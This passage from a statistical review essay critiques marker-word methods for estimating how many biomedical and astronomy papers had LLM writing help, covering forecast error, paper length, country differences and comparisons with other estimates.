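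If authors used LLMs on either all or none of a Methods section, and every assisted crop contained a marker, the crops would give the same result as the whole sections. Holzwarth and colleagues take the large drop as a sign that LLM use varies within the Methods section. They also conclude that authors are about twice as likely to use an LLM on a paragraph of the Discussion (68%) as on a paragraph of the Methods (32%).

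This comparison is fair only if the method detects assisted passages equally well in both sections, and two other studies give some reason to doubt that it does. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the words whose use surged after LLMs arrived are about twice as frequent in abstracts as in the bodies of papers. That ratio was the same before and after the surge, so the words must have become more common by about the same factor in both places. Saad and Ting found that in astronomy papers, marker words rose by a similar factor in every section they examined. If authors used LLMs half as often for Methods, marker words should have risen less there.

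A low density of marker words could make crops from some sections look less LLM-assisted than they are. Suppose an LLM doubles the use of marker words, and unassisted passages contain an average of two words from the set in one section and one in another. By the formula $1-e^{-(k-1)\lambda}$ from the discussion of the simulation, the estimate would recover 86% of the true LLM share in the first section and 63% in the second. A true share of 75% in both would appear as 65% and 47%. Choosing a larger word set for the sparser section partly corrects this, but the true difference between Discussion and Methods may well be smaller than the estimates of 68% and 32% suggest.

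The 40% for crops from full papers is also lower than the section estimates suggest. An average of the four sections' December estimates, weighted by their median lengths, is about 49%. The formula uses different weights. If $w_s$ is the share of text that comes from section $s$, and $p_s$ and $\beta_s$ are that section's expected frequency and estimate for the same word set, the combined estimate is

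$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_s w_s\,(1-p_s)\,\beta_s}{\sum_s w_s\,(1-p_s)}.$$

Sections therefore count for more if many of their passages would contain no marker if nobody used LLMs. These probably include methods sections, whose low estimate of 32% would pull the result down.

Combining the crops with the full papers gives a rough estimate of how much of an assisted paper's text had LLM help. If 89% of December's papers had some help and 40% to 49% of all passages did, the average is about half. This estimate is too low if the crops miss many lightly edited passages.

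### Do the section estimates fit the 89%?

The preprint includes no check of whether its estimates for sections and full papers are compatible, but the published figures are enough to do one. A full paper is LLM-assisted if at least one of its sections is. The share for full papers must therefore be at least 78%, the share for Discussion sections, which is the highest of any section.

At the other extreme, suppose that authors decided separately for each section whether to use an LLM, with no connection between the decisions. The share of papers without help in any section would then be

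$$0.37 \times 0.46 \times 0.42 \times 0.22 \approx 0.016,$$

and about 98% of papers would be assisted. In practice, someone who uses an LLM for one section is more likely to use it for the others, so the true figure should be between 78% and 98%. The 89% estimate is, and the earlier ones pass the same test: 19% lies between 14% and 39% for 2023, 52% between 43% and 81% for 2024, and 77% between 68% and 95% for 2025.

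The December figures also imply that half of the papers with no LLM help in the Discussion had help elsewhere. Of every 100 papers, 22 had no help in the Discussion, and 11 of those had help in another section. If authors had decided independently for each section whether to use an LLM, the share would have been 93% instead of half. Half is plausible if some authors use LLMs throughout, some use them for particular sections and some avoid them altogether.

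This test is easy to pass, however, since any estimate between 78% and 98% would succeed. All the estimates come from the same papers and the same kind of trend line, so an error could raise every section's estimate and therefore the limits too.

### How an error in the forecast changes the estimate

When nearly every paper contains a marker word, the estimate depends on the few that don't. As the calculation of the standard error showed, each point by which the forecast is too low raises the estimate by about $(1-\hat\beta)/(1-p_{\text{human}})$ points. In 2025, 95% of full papers contained a word from the 251-word set. The table shows what different forecasts would make of that observation:

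| Expected frequency | Marker-free papers expected per 1,000 | Marker-free papers observed per 1,000 | Estimate | Effect of one more point in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 160 | 50 | 69% | −2.0 points |
| 88% | 120 | 50 | 58% | −3.5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50% | −5.0 points |

The first row is close to the actual forecast. Raising that forecast by six points would lower the estimate by 19 points, even though the observed papers are the same in every row. Each further increase in the forecast lowers the estimate by more than the last, so a calculation that assumes a constant effect understates how much a large forecasting error changes the estimate.

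An error in the trend line affects high estimates less than low ones because of the factor $1-\hat\beta$, which is small when few of the expected marker-free papers remain. For example, the trend line might predict 100 marker-free papers per 1,000 when the correct number is 90. If only 10 marker-free papers remain, the estimate should have been 89% instead of 90%. If 70 remain, it should have been 22% instead of 30%.

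The preprint's text does not give the observed and expected frequencies behind the 89%, but the 251-word set puts limits on them. The 89% comes from a larger set that includes all 251 words, so without LLMs at most about 16% of papers would contain none of its words. An estimate of 89% means that about 11% of these expected marker-free papers remained, which is at most 1.8% of all papers. The sample averages about 11,000 papers a month. If December 2025 was typical, the estimate is therefore based on at most about 200 marker-free papers, compared with up to 1,800 expected from the trend line.

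Even without the exact frequencies, it is possible to work out how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the result:

| Correct number of marker-free papers, compared with the forecast | LLM share for December 2025 |
|---|---|
| One and a half times as many | 93% |
| As many as forecast | 89% |
| Three quarters as many | 85% |
| Half as many | 78% |
| A quarter as many | 56% |

How easily such an error could happen depends on the word set. If the trend line predicted that 16% of papers would be marker-free, it would have to be off by eight points to be double the true share. If it predicted 4%, an error of two points would be enough.

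The published standard error of 3 points implies that the forecast share of marker-free papers has a standard error of about a quarter of its value. An error of two standard errors would therefore put the forecast off by about half. By this rough calculation, the two-standard-error range around the 89% is closer to 78–93% than to the symmetrical 83–95%.

### Counting markers per word in astronomy

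Saad and Ting's astronomy estimate, published in September 2026, accounts for the length of each paper. They counted 38 marker words, ranging from "delve" and "tapestry" to "comprehensive" and "robust", in the combined text of each paper's main sections, leaving out the abstract, references and acknowledgments. They did this for 207,111 papers first posted between January 2015 and June 2026.

For a paper of length $L$, posted at time $t$, their model expects the following numbers of marker words:

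$$\mu_{\text{human}} = L\,r(\text{topic},t), \qquad \mu_{\text{LLM}} = k_t\,\mu_{\text{human}}.$$

Here $r$ is the rate per word in unassisted writing, which can vary by field of astronomy and over time, and $k_t$ is the factor by which LLM help raises it. Individual papers vary widely around these averages, so the model estimates the LLM share that best explains the counts in all the papers rather than classifying each one.

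The counts alone don't determine that share, because if markers are twice as common as normal, LLMs may have doubled their rate in every paper or tripled it in half of them. So Saad and Ting estimated $k_t$ from the 392 papers whose authors declare LLM use. Finding these papers took care because a search for chatbot names in astronomy also returns mentions of the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude. The normal rate comes from about 106,000 papers from before 2020, which the model treats as written without LLMs.

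That leaves the rate in unassisted writing after 2020, for which Saad and Ting tried three baselines:

- The *linear* baseline continues the trend from before 2020. Marker words were already becoming more common then, so it attributes part of the later rise to ordinary change and gives the lowest estimate.
- The *frozen* baseline keeps the rate at its 2020 level and gives the highest estimate.
- The *tracked* baseline follows the drift of ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "measured", and gives a result in between.

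With the linear baseline, which the researchers prefer, an estimated 54% of papers from 2025 were LLM-assisted, with a 95% interval from 46% to 62%. The estimate was 20% for 2024 and 87% for the first half of 2026. Other baselines raise the 2025 estimate by as much as 26 percentage points, so the choice of baseline matters more than the statistical error. Across all the variants they tried, including changes to the calibration, the 2025 estimate never fell below 36%.

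Saad and Ting also tested their model on artificial data, made by increasing the marker counts in a known share of real papers posted before 2020. When simulated LLM help multiplied the marker rate by at least 2.5, the model recovered the share to within two or three percentage points. When it multiplied the rate by only 1.5, the model's estimate was within six points on average, provided that the data included some declared papers and at least 15% of papers were assisted. Unlike the data in the biomedical simulation, these data have realistic lengths and topics. But Saad and Ting gave the model the correct baseline, so this test also doesn't show how accurate the estimates are when the baseline is wrong.

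telescoper, a journal editor who blogs about astronomy, objects that language was changing long before LLMs and would like to see the same comparison between 2006–2010 and 2011–2015. That is slightly unfair to the linear baseline, which does allow for earlier change. It is still a good suggestion, because it would show how often vocabulary departs from its trend without any help from LLMs. The catalog that Saad and Ting used goes back to 1992, so the papers are available.

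The 87% for early 2026 is close to the 89% for biomedicine, but this is partly a coincidence, because the two estimates cover papers written at different times. Many of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 were written earlier that year or before, when the astronomy estimate, which goes by posting date, was much lower than 87%. A simpler calculation for 2026 suggests a share of 75%. Markers were about 2.5 times as common as normal in all papers and 3 times as common in papers declaring LLM use, which gives (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 75%.

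### A test with neutral words

The most serious challenge to the full-paper estimate comes from Saad and Ting, who tested the preprint's estimator on the full texts of their astronomy papers. With the 38 marker words, it gave an LLM share of 47% for 2025. With the ten neutral words, it gave 51%, although the result should have been close to zero because LLMs have no reason to add "galaxy" or "redshift" to a paper. Fifteen common hedges and intensifiers, such as "typical" and "considerable", gave a similar figure.

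The hedges are a less convincing control because they include "significant", which LLMs are known to favor. The neutral words are hard to dismiss as a control because their use per word of text had barely changed.

Saad and Ting blame the growing length of papers. The median body of an astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Unexpected growth in length by a factor $g$ has the same effect on the formula as an LLM that multiplies the use of marker words by $g$. The result is $1-e^{-(g-1)\lambda}$ even if nobody has used an LLM, where λ is again the average number of set words in an unassisted text. A method that records only whether a word is present can't distinguish papers that are 10% longer from papers with 10% more markers per page. The false LLM shares can be large:

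| Papers expected to contain a word from the set | Papers 5% longer than forecast | 10% longer | 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (λ = 2) | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 95% (λ = 3) | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 99.3% (λ = 5) | 22% | 39% | 63% |

These figures refer to growth in length beyond the trend. If papers lengthen at a steady pace, word frequencies rise steadily too, and the trend line already includes most of that rise. Suppose astronomy papers grew by the same number of words every year from 2015 to 2025, and a word set appeared in 86% of them in 2022. Extending a straight line from 2018–2022 to 2025 would then give an LLM share of about −7%. The estimate is negative because the line keeps climbing at the same pace while the true frequency levels off as it approaches 100%.

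Steady growth therefore can't account for the 51%, at least not with the trend line that Holzwarth and colleagues use. Papers may have lengthened faster after 2022. To produce the 51% with a set of words found in 95% of papers, they would have had to be about 24% longer than the earlier trend implied. Saad and Ting give the median length only for 2015 and 2025, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

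Another possibility is that the neutral words were too common for the method. Almost every astronomy paper probably contains "observed", "measured" or "sample". If the forecast was 98% and the observed frequency was 99%, the formula would give 50% from a one-point difference. Saad and Ting do not say whether their neutral words would have passed the preprint's limits on the standard error and the expected frequency.

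The test still shows that the estimator can fail badly on full texts, and Holzwarth and colleagues report no similar test on biomedical papers. They could choose neutral words with the same range of frequencies as the 379 markers, run them through the same threshold search and see how far the result is from zero. This check would detect unexpected growth in length and other changes that affect all words, and it would need no new data.

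### How much could length matter for the 89%?

An error of the size found in astronomy would affect the biomedical estimate much less. A false result of 51% means that the correct number of marker-free papers was 51% lower than the forecast. Making the same correction to the December estimate of 89% gives 1 − 0.11/0.49, or 78%. Making it to the 47% for astronomy's marker words leaves no evidence of LLM use. This is only an illustration, because the size of the error depends on how common the chosen words are and how quickly papers in the field have grown.

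Longer papers alone could hardly explain the 89% estimate. Papers from December 2025 would have to be 74% longer than the trend implied if the word set was expected in 95% of papers, and still 44% longer if it was expected in 99.3%. The preprint doesn't give lengths by year, but increases that large within three years would be hard to miss.

The crops provide better evidence because they have the same length in every year. For December 2025, they give an LLM share of 68% in the Discussion, so at least 68% of papers had some LLM help if the trend line for the crops is right. At most 21 of the 89 percentage points depend on using longer texts. Some of those 21 points must reflect real LLM use, since a single passage misses any LLM use elsewhere in the paper.

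Counts per word support the conclusion that most of the change is not due to length. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, tracks marker words per 10,000 words of abstract. The rate rose slowly from 22.3 in 2015 to 25.9 in 2022, staying within 2.5% of its trend. In 2025 it was 55.4, against a forecast of 27.0. In the full texts of astronomy papers, the rate of marker words in 2025 was 2.6 times its 2015–2019 level.

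Cropping passages to the same length, however, does not control for how many different words they contain, and a more varied passage is more likely to include any particular word. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee counted the different words in each abstract. The average stayed between 87 and 88 from 2018 to 2023, then rose to 98 in 2026, while the abstracts became only about 2% longer.

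LLMs probably caused part of that increase. In Lee's experiment with older abstracts, rewriting by two commercial models made the vocabulary more varied, but light polishing made no difference. Correcting for all the added variety, including whatever came from LLMs, reduced the largest frequency gap for a single word in 2026 from 16.1 to 13.8 points. The correction could be larger for sets of words that appear in nearly every text, because a small change in expected frequency has a bigger effect on the estimate there.

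## Differences between countries and their effect on the total

Holzwarth and colleagues also estimated the 2025 LLM share for each of the 20 countries with the most papers, assigning each paper to the country of its first author's first affiliation. The table shows twelve of these countries and two larger groups. The expected frequencies are calculated from the preprint's rounded figures, so they can be off by about one point in countries with a low LLM share and by up to four in countries with a high one.

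| First author's country | Papers with a marker, 2022 | Expected, 2025 | Observed, 2025 | LLM share, 2025 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 73% | 96% | 85% | 2 points |
| China | 75% | 83% | 97% | 82% | 2 |
| Taiwan | 77% | 80% | 96% | 80% | 4 |
| Iran | 68% | 73% | 94% | 78% | 3 |
| Spain | 86% | 90% | 97% | 70% | 7 |
| India | 86% | 87% | 96% | 69% | 5 |
| Japan | 68% | 69% | 86% | 55% | 4 |
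| Germany | 90% | 91% | 96% | 53% | 4 |
| United States | 93% | 95% | 97% | 39% | 5 |
| France | 88% | 90% | 93% | 33% | 11 |
| Australia | 91% | 93% | 95% | 31% | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 93% | 95% | 28% | 7 |
| *Mainly English-speaking countries* | 92% | 94% | 96% | 37% | 3 |
| *All other countries* | 79% | 82% | 95% | 72% | 2 |

The mainly English-speaking group consists of Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the UK and the US. South Africa fits this description poorly, since most people there have a first language other than English, but it accounts for very few of the group's papers.

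The difference between the two groups is 35 points, nearly ten times its standard error. The order of individual countries is much less certain. South Korea, China and Taiwan are too close together to rank, and so are France, Australia and the UK.

Other studies found a similar pattern. In the 2024 abstracts that Kobak and colleagues analyzed, the plain frequency gap was about 5 points for the UK and Australia and about 20 points for China, South Korea and Taiwan. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) found higher LLM use in biology preprints from China and continental Europe than in those from North America and the UK. In 王's story, Kobak calls the result unsurprising because researchers who aren't native English speakers often use LLMs to translate text and polish grammar.

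### One word set for every country

Holzwarth and colleagues used the same 251 marker words for every country instead of searching for the best threshold in each, because they also wanted to compare how often authors in different countries use the same words. The threshold that was best for all full papers gave a larger set of words, but that set produced unreliable estimates for single countries, so they used the threshold two steps below it. The smaller set gives an estimate of 68% for all papers from 2025, so the country estimates should be compared with that figure rather than with the main estimate of 77%.

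The preprint warns that some country figures may be too low as a result. Japan's is probably one of them. Without LLMs, about 31% of Japanese papers would have contained none of the 251 words, so a larger set could catch more assisted papers and still leave enough marker-free ones to measure. For the UK, where only 7% would have been marker-free, a smaller set would make the estimate less sensitive to the trend line.

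Other evidence suggests that Japan's 55% is too low. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the complexity of vocabulary and sentences in 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. Compared with British and American authors, Chinese authors began to write with longer words and shorter sentences in 2024. Japanese and Korean authors showed similar changes. German and French authors showed little or no consistent change, and Indian and Italian authors fell in between. The preprint ranks these countries in a similar order, except that it puts Japan 30 percentage points below South Korea.

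### Why the low figures are fragile

The estimate for the UK depends on a difference of about two percentage points. The trend line predicted a marker in about 93% of British papers, and 95% had one. The following calculation shows what happens to the estimates for the UK and China if the trend line is slightly wrong:

| Correct expected frequency, compared with the forecast | UK | China |
|---|---|---|
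| One point lower | 38% | 83% |
| As forecast | 29% | 82% |
| One point higher | 17% | 81% |
| Two points higher | 0% | 80% |

The UK estimate is 29% here and 28% in the preprint because of rounding. An error of one point in the trend line moves the UK estimate by about ten points and the Chinese estimate by about one. The UK's standard error of 7 points therefore implies that its trend line is accurate to within about 0.7 points, which is a demanding assumption for a straight line fitted to five years of data. Canada's estimate of 46% has a standard error of 14 points, so the range within two standard errors is 18% to 74%.

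China's trend line has a different weakness. Marker words were already becoming more common in Chinese papers before ChatGPT, and the line continues that rise, from 75% in 2022 to somewhere between 80% and 86% in 2025. If the rise had ended in 2022, the estimate would be 88% instead of 82%.

The contrast between the two groups is more reliable than the low figures. If people writing without LLMs had picked up enough new vocabulary to make marker-free papers a quarter less common everywhere, the corrected estimates would be 16% for the mainly English-speaking countries and 63% for the others. If marker-free papers had instead become a quarter more common, the estimates would be 50% and 78%. The difference is 47 points in the first case and 28 in the second, so an error that affects all countries alike is unlikely to have created it.

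### Less use or better-hidden use?

Kobak and colleagues suggested in 2025 that native English speakers may use LLMs as often as non-native speakers but leave fewer marker words in their papers, because they may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words in a chatbot's suggestions. Native speakers may also ask for lighter edits.

The formula from the discussion of the simulation shows how large this effect would have to be to explain the difference. Without LLMs, about 6% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries would contain none of the marker words in the set, which corresponds to an average of 2.8 per paper. If LLM help raised that average by only a quarter, the method would recover about half of the true LLM share. A true share of 72%, the same as the estimate for the other countries, would then appear as roughly 37%. The calculation assumes that marker words occur independently,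 but it shows that these data can't rule out equal LLM use in the two groups of countries.

Lin and colleagues had LLMs polish abstracts by Chinese authors and by native English speakers. Both groups' texts changed in the same direction, so LLMs leave traces in native speakers' writing too. But the test left out the step that matters here, in which authors can reject the LLM's changes.

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller difference. It analyzed more than two million full texts from PMC, mainly sections such as the Introduction and Discussion, and estimated the share of sentences that an LLM had generated. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share rose from 4% to 20% in countries where English is not the main language and from 6% to 17% in those where it is.

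The study's abstract reports these changes as growth of 400% and 183%. Those percentages exaggerate the contrast because the starting values predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly false alarms. The rises are 16 and 11 percentage points. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Liu and colleagues found that the share of AI-generated sentences rose by an average of only 2 percentage points more in the countries where English is not the main language.

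These figures don't contradict 37% and 72%, because they measure the share of sentences rather than papers and the data end a year before the preprint's. But they give some reason to think that the difference in LLM use is smaller than estimated from marker words. Liu and colleagues also followed scientists who published both before and after ChatGPT's release, and again found a larger increase among those in countries where English is not the main language, so new authors can't account for all of the difference.

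Language is part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between the increase in a country's AI-generated text and an index of its adults' English skills. Holzwarth and colleagues instead treat the 2022 frequency of marker words as a rough measure of how well authors know English, since many of the words are uncommon. Its correlation with the LLM share also works out at about −0.65 across the 20 countries. But the gap between the estimates for France (33%) and Spain (70%) suggests that other factors matter too, even allowing for the large standard errors.

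### The vocabularies converge

In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. In 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Holzwarth and colleagues describe this as strong linguistic convergence driven by LLM use.

The gap between the two groups must narrow somewhat as both figures approach 100%, so the share of papers without markers is a better guide. In 2022, 21% of papers from the other countries had no markers, compared with 8% from the mainly English-speaking ones, a ratio of 2.6. By 2025 the shares were 5% and 4%, a ratio of about 1.25. Extending the earlier trend lines to 2025 gives 18% and 6%, so those trends would not have closed the gap. Chinese papers had been 18 points behind American ones but now contain markers just as often. Japanese papers have not caught up, and 14% still have no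 markers.

The convergence applies to a particular list of words and may not extend to writing in general. The preprint cites an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' study, then called *ChatGPT as linguistic equalizer?*, in support of the idea. In the current version, polishing made words longer and sentences simpler in both groups, but the differences between the groups largely remained. If LLMs move everyone's writing in the same direction, the groups can come closer only when one uses LLMs more often or accepts more of the changes.

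### Which papers the pooled estimate describes

Unequal use also affects the estimate for all countries together. Because the formula measures the drop in marker-free papers, it gives the LLM share among papers that would otherwise have been marker-free, provided that every assisted paper contains a marker. Call this share $\beta_0$, and call the share among all other papers $\beta_1$. The LLM share among all papers is

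$$\beta = (1-p_{\text{human}})\,\beta_0 + p_{\text{human}}\,\beta_1.$$

The shares $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ are equal only if LLM use is unrelated to whether a paper would have contained a marker without an LLM. In the country table, the countries with the fewest markers in 2022 generally have the highest LLM shares, which suggests that the two are related.

Holzwarth and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but their table makes it possible to estimate its size approximately. The calculation below is not in the preprint:

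| | Mainly English-speaking countries | All other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | 32% | 68% |
| Expected marker-free papers in the group | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Share of all expected marker-free papers | 14% | 86% |
| Estimated LLM share | 37% | 72% |

Weighting the two LLM shares by number of papers gives an average of 61%. Weighting them by expected marker-free papers gives 67%, close to the preprint's pooled estimate of 68%. The pooled estimate therefore gives papers from mainly English-speaking countries less than half the weight they would have by number, and it is about six points higher than the average weighted by number of papers.

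The result is approximate, partly because the preprint's sample sizes cover 2017 to 2025 and the mix of countries changed over that time. If papers from the other countries made up 75% of the total in 2025, the two averages would be 63% and 68%. Some papers also lack a known country. The preprint reports a known country for 80.2% of papers, but the two groups in its table add up to 88.2% of the sample, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

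Using the 20 separate countries instead of two groups gives averages of 57% and 65%. Both are lower because smaller countries are missing, but the difference grows to about seven points. In general, the error from unequal use between groups is

$$\beta_0 - \beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\beta_g,\ 1-p_g)}{1-p_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\beta_g$ and $p_g$ are the LLM share and expected frequency in group $g$, and the covariance weights each group by its number of papers. The error is positive if groups with more expected marker-free papers also use LLMs more.

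The same effect probably raises the 89% for December 2025, but the preprint has no country estimates for that month. If, hypothetically, the LLM share were 53% in mainly English-speaking countries and 95% elsewhere, the formula would give 89% with the weights from the table, while the average over all papers would be 82%. This gap has to shrink as LLM use becomes nearly universal, because the groups can then no longer differ much. But the 89% comes from a larger word set, and if adding words makes marker-free papers rarer faster in mainly English-speaking countries than elsewhere, those countries get even less weight in the estimate.

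### What remains without the assumption

Without an assumption about how LLM use relates to marker words, the word counts are weak evidence of the LLM share. Of every 1,000 papers in 2025, about 840 would have contained at least one of the 251 marker words anyway, and another 110 gained one. If the trend line is right, those 110 must have had LLM help. Anywhere from none to all of the 840 could also have had help, because they would contain a marker either way. The LLM share could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 95%, even if every assisted paper contains a marker.

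The 11% is the unadjusted frequency gap, which rescaling was meant to improve on. Rescaling gives a higher lower bound only by assuming that authors who would have used a marker anyway were at least as likely to use an LLM as those who would not. The country data cast doubt on this assumption.

The bottom of the range is unrealistic because it would mean that no author who would have used one of the 251 words unaided ever asked a chatbot for help. But the range shows how much of the 68% depends on an assumption about the 840 papers, in which checking only for the presence of a marker can't reveal LLM use.

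Counting every occurrence of a marker would provide some of the missing information. If an author would have used two markers and an LLM adds three, the count rises from two to five, although the paper contains a marker either way. Saad and Ting count occurrences in astronomy papers, so papers that would have contained markers anyway also contribute to their estimate.

### Estimating within smaller groups

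A more direct remedy is to estimate the LLM share separately in groups of similar papers and then average the results by number of papers:

$$\hat\beta = \sum_g w_g\,\hat\beta_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of all papers. LLM use then has to be unrelated to marker words only within each group, which is easier to believe than for the archive as a whole. Grouping does not remove the assumption. With the two language groups, the plain gaps still average only about 10 points, so the share that the data can prove hardly changes.

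LLM use varies within countries as well as between them. The detector study *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* by Richard She (2026) flagged AI-written passages in 32% of South Korean papers from 2025, 26% of Chinese ones and 7.4% of American ones. The detector flagged more than one passage in 20 of the American papers. All 20 had first authors whose names did not look English, and ten of those names were Chinese. This pattern suggests that LLM use is linked to first language within the United States as well as between countries, although a name is a poor guide to someone's first language.

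An invented example shows how this could distort a country's estimate. Suppose one group of authors writes 30% of American papers and used LLMs for 48% of them. Without LLMs, 12% of this group's papers would be marker-free. A second group writes the other 70% and used LLMs for 16% of them. Without LLMs, 2% of its papers would be marker-free. The formula gives 39%, the same as the preprint's estimate for the US, but the true share is 26%.

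Liu and colleagues found larger increases in AI-generated text among corresponding authors who were early in their careers or had fewer publications and citations, and among those at lower-ranked institutions. This would bias the pooled estimate only if these authors also tend to use fewer marker words when writing without LLMs, which the study did not examine.

The papers could also be divided by research field. In the 2024 abstracts that Kobak and colleagues studied, the plain gap was about 20 points for computational fields and 41 for computational papers from China, compared with 13.5 for PubMed as a whole. Grouping by the authors' gender would add little, since the gap was 11 points for men and 10 for women.

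Paper length matters because long papers rarely lack a marker word. Suppose that marker words occur at a constant rate and that 16% of papers of median length, about 5,200 words, would contain none of the 251 words. The same would then be true of about 41% of papers with 2,500 words, but only 2% of those with 10,700 words, and a short paper would count about 18 times as much as a long one in the pooled estimate. Nobody has published LLM shares by length for these papers, so it isn't clear whether this weighting raises or lowers the total. Grouping papers by length is also complicated, because an LLM can make a paper longer and so move it into another group.

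Dividing the papers into smaller groups makes the estimates noisier. Even with 64,347 papers in the sample, the UK's estimate has a standard error of 7 points. A group such as British neuroscience papers of medium length would have far fewer papers and a less reliable trend line. Choosing a separate word set for each group would help, since groups whose authors use many markers need smaller sets. But picking the highest estimate in each of hundreds of small groups would worsen the upward bias from the threshold search.

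Statisticians often handle small groups with *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, furthest where the data are weakest. Saad and Ting use this approach for eight subject classes in astronomy. Each class has its own normal rate of marker words, LLM share and factor by which LLMs raise the rate. The estimated LLM share for 2025 ranges from 44% for instrumentation to 65% for cosmology.

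Saad and Ting's study is the closest published response to the problem of unequal LLM use by authors with different writing habits, although they do not raise the issue themselves. Their model has no information on authors' countries or first languages, even though they mention the growing share of authors writing in a second language as one reason normal word use changes. Holzwarth and colleagues already have each paper's journal and length, and the country for most papers, so they could repeat their analysis with this kind of model without collecting new data.

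## Comparison with detectors, surveys and other estimates

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 52% of full papers from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 had LLM help. Most other estimates are lower. They list word-based estimates from other studies for 2024 and 2025 that range from 4% to 57%, and a text detector flagged 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025. Survey results are closer to their estimates. In mid-2025, about 71% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing. These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to.

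### Other estimates from word counts

Kyle Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), in the journal PNAS, comes nearest to the preprint's result. It covers 7.3 million full papers from four publishers. Gray, and separately Kousha and Thelwall, calculated frequency gaps for 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used a mixture model on 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The figures below come from the preprint's own overview of the literature:

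| Study | Texts | Method | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Full papers in Dimensions | Frequency gap | 2024 | 12% |
| Kousha and Thelwall | Full papers in Dimensions, OpenAlex and PMC | Frequency gap | 2024 | 16% |
| Liang and colleagues | Abstracts, computer science preprints | Mixture model | September 2024 | 23% |
| Liang and colleagues | Abstracts, Nature portfolio journals | Mixture model | September 2024 | 9% |
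| Siler | Full papers from Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLoS | Distribution overlap | 2024 / 2025 | 36% / 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers in PMC | Rescaled lower bound | 2024 / 2025 | 52% / 77% |

Both frequency gaps are compatible with the preprint. A plain gap equals the LLM share multiplied by the amount by which LLM help raises the chance that a paper contains one of the chosen words. If 52% of papers were assisted, Gray's 12% requires a rise of only 23 percentage points, say from 20% of papers to 43%, and Kousha and Thelwall's 16% requires 31 points. But a 12% gap would also fit an LLM share of 30% and a rise of 40 points. The gaps are therefore evidence against very low LLM shares, but they do little to narrow down where above 16% the true share lies.

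Siler's method uses more of the information in each paper. As Holzwarth and colleagues describe it, Siler compared how often papers used marker words per 1,000 words before and after 2022. Each period gives a curve showing how many papers have each rate, and the less the two curves overlap, the higher the estimate. In its simplest form, such an estimate is one minus the area that the curves share. If the later papers are a mixture of assisted and unassisted ones, and unassisted writing has not changed, then

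$$1-\int \min(f_{\text{before}}, f_{\text{after}})\,dr = \beta\left[1-\int \min(f_{\text{human}}, f_{\text{LLM}})\,dr\right],$$

where $r$ is the rate of marker words and each $f$ is one of the curves.

The result equals the true LLM share only if assisted and unassisted papers never have the same rate of marker words. Many must have the same rate, because some people often use words like "crucial" without an LLM and some LLM users accept only a few changes. This is why the preprint calls Siler's figure an underestimate. If the distributions of marker-word rates for the two groups overlapped by about 26%, a true share of 77% would produce an estimate of 57%.

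The formula also explains why Siler's estimates are so much higher than the frequency gaps. If each paper is recorded only as containing a marker or not, the same calculation gives the frequency gap, and most of the difference between a paper with two markers and one with twelve is lost.

Siler's estimates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are 12%, 36% and 57%, or 63%, 69% and 74% of the preprint's estimates for those years. The two series rise at a similar pace, although Siler's papers come from many disciplines. Papers are getting longer, which could inflate the preprint's estimates but has less effect on Siler's rates per 1,000 words. However, a general change in how people write since 2022 would raise both sets of estimates.

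Liang and colleagues' mixture model takes $p_{\text{LLM}}$, a word's frequency in LLM-assisted text, from samples that researchers generate themselves, so its result depends on their prompts. Suppose a word appears in 30% of unassisted abstracts and 50% of real LLM-assisted ones, and that 60% of abstracts are assisted. The word then appears in 42% of all abstracts. If the researchers' prompt produces the word in 80% of their samples, the model gives an LLM share of (42 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 24%. If the prompt produces it in only 45%, the model gives 80%.

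Liang and colleagues also set out to measure "LLM-modified content", so an abstract in which a chatbot rewrote two sentences out of ten should count for less in their estimate than one it rewrote completely. The preprint's method is meant to count both in full.

The United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview* gives 10.3% for biomedical abstracts in September 2024, based on an analysis that matches Liang and colleagues' in size and period. The preprint's estimate for PMC abstracts from 2024 is three times as high. Part of the gap may be due to the PMC sample, which probably leans toward journals with more LLM use. Publication delays are unlikely to help explain it, because Liang and colleagues' biomedical texts include preprints, which appear sooner after writing than journal articles and should therefore show more LLM use. The choice of prompts could explain the rest, but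 nobody has rerun the mixture model on the PMC abstracts to check.

### Is a change in vocabulary a measure of use?

A more basic objection applies to all these methods. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Topaz and Bahl argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common LLM use is. They also object to using it to identify what makes researchers more likely to use LLMs.

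Calibrating an estimate of the LLM share would require testing the method on several collections of real papers with known shares, some low and some high. Holzwarth and colleagues' simulation has known shares, but its texts are random draws from invented word frequencies. Lee responded to the objection with placebo tests on years before ChatGPT, but these check the method only where the true share is zero, so they can't show whether an estimate of 77% is accurate.

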